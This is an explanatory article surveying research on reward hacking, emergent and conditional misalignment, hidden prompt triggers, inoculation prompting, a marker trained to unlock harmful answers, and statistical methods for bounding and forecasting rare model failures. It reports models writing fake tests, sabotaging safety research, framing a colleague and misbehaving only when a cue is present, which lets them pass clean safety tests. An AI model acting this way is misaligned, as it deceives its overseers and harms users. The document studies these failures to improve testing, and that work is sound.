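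The extent of the spread may not carry over to misconduct either. Other training had little reason to discourage goblins, whereas developers usually penalise lying or sabotage when they detect it, which could keep such behaviour from spreading. On the other hand, a harmless habit may spread less than a harmful one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with the Playful Mentor prompt, the gap between the training prompt and other prompts was 61.9 points for goblins but only 26.0 for sycophancy and 18.5 for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers didn't intend. (These gaps also depend on how strongly the model learned each behaviour, so they are only a rough comparison.)

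The same researchers used RL to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted meaningless tests that the model wrote itself. Training used a single system prompt describing a programmer. Afterwards, the model gave wrong solutions with fake tests in 49.8 per cent of its answers under that prompt, and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade such cheating. A version of the drift penalty kept the rate at or below 0.2 per cent under all four prompts tested, including the one used in training, and preserved most of the improvement in programming. Forbidding cheating in the prompt did not appear to reduce it in the model trained without the penalty, so an instruction like the one OpenAI gave Codex can't be relied on to contain a more serious habit.

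## Misconduct that appears when a prompt resembles training

The small Qwen model that wrote fake tests to satisfy a faulty grader was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in an unintended way. This behaviour appears only when a task has a loophole, and training preserves it because it earns reward on those tasks.

Coding tasks have many loopholes. In a common type of task, an agent must fix a bug in published software, and tests decide whether the fix works. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, agents sometimes based their fix on one the software's maintainers had already published, which they found, for instance, by installing a newer release and reading its code. The developers had another agent search the tasks for loopholes, and kept closing them until it found no more.

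It is hard to find every loophole in advance. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another model, describes an audit of the training tasks before the run began, yet the developers still merged 305 fixes across 114 task repositories during training. Some tasks were broken, and others leaked their answers. One public collection, for example, left the original repair in the software's version history.

A copied repair does limited harm by itself. Researchers worry more about what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating.

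### From insecure code to broad misconduct

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every example answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80 per cent of new coding tasks, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of ordinary questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

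Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. An assistant that quietly puts a security flaw into someone's program appears to wish the user harm. The training answers fit "write insecure code" and "act against the user" equally well, but only the second would affect how the model answers questions about other subjects.

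The fine-tuned models also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to write them as Python strings, which made the exchange look more like a coding task. This format even produced misaligned answers in models that had seemed unaffected. Resemblance to training was therefore part of the trigger, although GPT-4o also misbehaved without it.

### Remedies that pass ordinary tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three ways of preventing this: mixing harmless examples into the bad data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and reframing the bad behaviour as acceptable. They asked each model ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the training data. Conditional misalignment is their term for misconduct that appears only with such a cue.

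In the clearest experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Fish recipes, which made up 20 per cent, included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and it did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But it gave some misaligned answers when questions unrelated to recipes mentioned fishing or the sea. The rate was 4.3 per cent when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

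The table shows results for models trained on insecure code. The cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string, except in the bottom row, where the prompt said the user was preparing materials for a class.

| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless chats as 10% of the data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
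| Harmless chats as 10% of the data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Harmless chats as 80% of the data | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Harmless chats as 80% of the data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Users ask for insecure code, for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing a small share of harmless chats into the training data was enough to make GPT-4o look safe in the ordinary test. Increasing that share from 10 to 80 per cent made little difference to its answers when the prompt contained the cue. This is probably because harmless chats correct the model only on prompts that look like chats, so a rule of behaving badly when the prompt looks like code still fits all the training data.

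Harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones reduced the problem with refusal, but the recipes suggest a limit to this remedy. The good and bad recipe examples differed only in whether the dish contained fish, and the model learned to use that difference as its trigger.

Training on harmless chats afterwards worked much better. About 10 of 2,400 answers (0.41 per cent) were still misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions. A developer could reasonably call that a large improvement, but the clean result without the cue doesn't show that the behaviour is gone. The teaching example is also less general than it looks, because GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the classroom cue.

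### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a more deliberate form of reframing. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out at deployment. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, training is less likely to change how the model acts in general.

The method suppresses a behaviour without removing it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), one of the papers that introduced it, reports that misconduct was easy to bring back in models trained on insecure code. Telling the model that it was evil worked, and telling it that it wrote insecure code worked to some degree. Even a system prompt saying that it wrote secure code had an effect.

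Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, benign system prompts, such as one describing the model as a truth-seeking AI, led to misaligned answers up to 31 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A prompt can trigger misconduct even when it means the opposite of the prompt used in training. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, all with the same unusual formatting instruction, among about 3,000 harmless examples. Models trained on this data without inoculation said they were Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when a question carried that instruction. The researchers then inoculated new models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected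 character". Without a system prompt, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, but with the inoculation prompt they did so in nearly all their answers. A prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only very similar prompts brought the persona back, so it is difficult to give developers a general rule.

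Two features of real RL appear to reduce this misconduct: the model learns from its own outputs, and it writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated the first by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With the same prompt present at test time, 11.6 per cent of its answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the false answers. Related prompts no longer had any effect. When the training answers included written reasoning, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, was 3.1 per cent under the inoculation prompt, compared with 18.4 per cent in an earlier version without reasoning. Part of that drop came from a change of format, because training on a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed already lowered the rate to 6.3 per cent.

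### After reinforcement learning

All these experiments used fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known evidence from RL in November 2025. They told models about ways to cheat, in the prompt or in synthetic documents, and then ran RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its products. In tests, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

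Anthropic's researchers then gave such models further safety training on prompts that resembled chats. In Dubiński and colleagues' summary, misconduct fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent. A developer who looked only at the chat results would have concluded that the training had worked. Inoculation prompting cut misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has since used it in training Claude. The tests behind that figure did not include the inoculation prompt, so they don't show what the models would do when given it.

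Researchers outside Anthropic have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the cheats, all four learned to use them, but the misalignment was inconsistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of misalignment across the tests was only 4.0 to 6.4 per cent, and the largest model showed hardly any increase. Much of the misconduct came from a test in which the model can frame a colleague. One small model that had learned about the cheats from documents framed the colleague 65 per cent of the time, although its average across all the tests was 12.8 per cent.

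Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Misalignment rose as the cheating began, and it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment at about the level of those honest runs. (Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from it in their models.)

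Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in training tasks. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when RL taught it to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on the researchers' scale compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. In this experiment, the model's stated view of reward hacking was a poor guide to how it would change when training rewarded that behaviour.

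Another experiment in 2026 produced a lot of reward hacking but almost no other misconduct. The researchers ran RL on two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, using a more varied set of coding tasks that the models could cheat on. Both models found the cheats without being told about them, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating. The cheating carried over to some new tasks, mainly those that resembled the training tasks or had an obvious score. But on the six tests from Anthropic's study, rates of misconduct stayed close to zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training. Broader misconduct did not appear even when the researchers added an instruction that called cheating terrible and evil while RL kept rewarding it.

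Fine-tuning the same two models on bad examples did make them broadly misaligned, so they weren't immune. One possible explanation is that varied tasks teach a model many separate tricks, while a few reliable cheats teach it that it is a cheater. Another is that describing the cheats beforehand, as the other teams did, links them to misconduct. The RL may also have been too weak or too short. Conditional misalignment can escape ordinary tests, so it would be worth asking these models ordinary moral questions inside prompts copied from their training.

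Reward hacking can therefore lead to broad misalignment, but not reliably. The published results may overstate the risk, because researchers have mentioned several earlier, unpublished attempts that failed.

### Harmful answers behind a marker

In the experiments described so far, the trigger was a by-product of the training data. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately created a trigger to see how precisely RL can confine a behaviour. They gave gpt-oss-20b each harmful request once plainly and once with a stylistic marker. A second model rewarded helpful answers when the marker was present and penalised compliance when it was absent.

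In 60 training steps, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 per cent on new harmful requests with the marker. It rose somewhat on requests in one other unusual style, but barely changed on plain requests or on requests in two further styles. A safety test using only plain requests would therefore have shown the model refusing about as often as before.

In the first section's terms, the gain from answering, Δ, was positive with the marker and negative without it, so answering only with the marker earned more reward than always refusing or always answering. OpenAI's training didn't penalise goblins in ordinary answers, which may be one reason the goblins spread and these harmful answers mostly didn't.

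Khursheed and colleagues also ran this RL on models that had first learned a constitution (character training). After 60 steps of harmful RL, these models answered 60 per cent of the marked requests harmfully, and after 120 steps their rate was nearly as high as that of the model without character training. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. Reminding them of the constitution afterwards did not restore their refusals.

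Harmful answers were delayed by about as much in a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so the delay did not come specifically from learning not to cause harm.

The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution with the same rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on the three versions gave harmful answers about equally often, so the reasons offered little protection here, although reasons had helped in Anthropic's experiments. However, Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each version, and loyalty to a country is an odd reason for being honest, so better reasons might do more.

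Character training had more effect on behaviour that the RL didn't directly reward. In a second experiment, RL on coding tasks with loopholes raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of cheating on one set of new coding problems from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on such problems, but on short writing tasks with an obvious way to game the score, they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same RL.

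The marker experiment was deliberately artificial. Half of each training batch carried the marker, and no responsible developer would openly reward harmful answers. The experiment also used only one fairly small model. It is good evidence that RL can produce a narrow and dangerous conditional policy, but it provides little evidence of how often that happens by accident.

### How much a clean test proves

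Even without hidden triggers, a test can miss behaviour that is simply rare. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, and developers test it on n prompts chosen at random from the same source. The probability that they see no misconduct is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of seeing no failures in n tests to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.1 per cent, which still allows about 10,000 failures in 10 million similar prompts.

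The bound applies to the average over the prompts that the developers sampled, and that average can be low even if the model often misbehaves when a prompt contains a rare trigger. Suppose that 1 test prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and that the model misbehaves on 22.3 per cent of those prompts, like the GPT-4o model trained on 80 per cent harmless chats, and never on any others. The overall rate is then 0.0001 × 0.223, or about 0.002 per cent, and 3,000 tests have a 94 per cent chance of finding no misbehaviour.

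If the trigger is equally rare in 10 million deployment prompts, the model misbehaves about 223 times, well within the bound. But suppose a tenth of those prompts come from a software company's tool that asks for every answer in a code template. The model now misbehaves about 223,000 times, a rate of 2.2 per cent, or 22 times the bound. The developers calculated the bound correctly, but they had sampled a different mix of prompts.

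Running more tests of the same kind is inefficient. In this example, a tester would need about 134,000 random prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, but only 12 if every prompt contained the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know about the bad training data is unlikely to guess the trigger, and that trying every possible one may be impractical. They suggest much broader tests, or tools that use the structure of the training data to search for unintended behaviour. Developers have an advantage over outside testers because they can take prompts from their own training tasks and put new questions into them.

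### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. But a model that refuses a request once might comply if asked the same thing a thousand times. The researchers therefore estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. If a developer sends n prompts once each, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

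1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of 10 million prompts has a one-in-10-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent.

Often most of the risk comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment is more likely to include them. Let Q(n) be the probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n prompts. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score

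ψ = −log(−log p)

and find that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by the same factor. In an invented example, the highest probability we expect to find is 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 100 prompts and 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) among 1,000 prompts, so the exponent shrinks to three quarters of its size. In the forecast, it shrinks by the same factor again with each further tenfold increase.

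| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

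Still, the method was more accurate than a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, which was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimating the highest probability is the more dangerous error, and the method did so in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. To test forecasts of misaligned actions, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about topics such as avoiding shutdown, under many different system prompts. They forecast its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer with an average error of only 0.05.

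Most of the forecasts about dangerous substances concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. This probability takes little computation but only approximates the risk that matters. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full answers to each prompt and checked whether they contained a telltale keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would have an elicitation probability above one half.

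The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when this changes. A hidden trigger can break this assumption. If no test prompt asks for a Python string, the ten highest scores all come from prompts without the cue, and a line fitted to them can't predict what happens when the cue appears. Jones and colleagues suggest running the calculation continuously on real prompts after release, which would make such changes less of a problem. If the software company's tool began to send prompts in a code template, the forecast would include those prompts' elicitation probabilities as soon as the developers sampled them.
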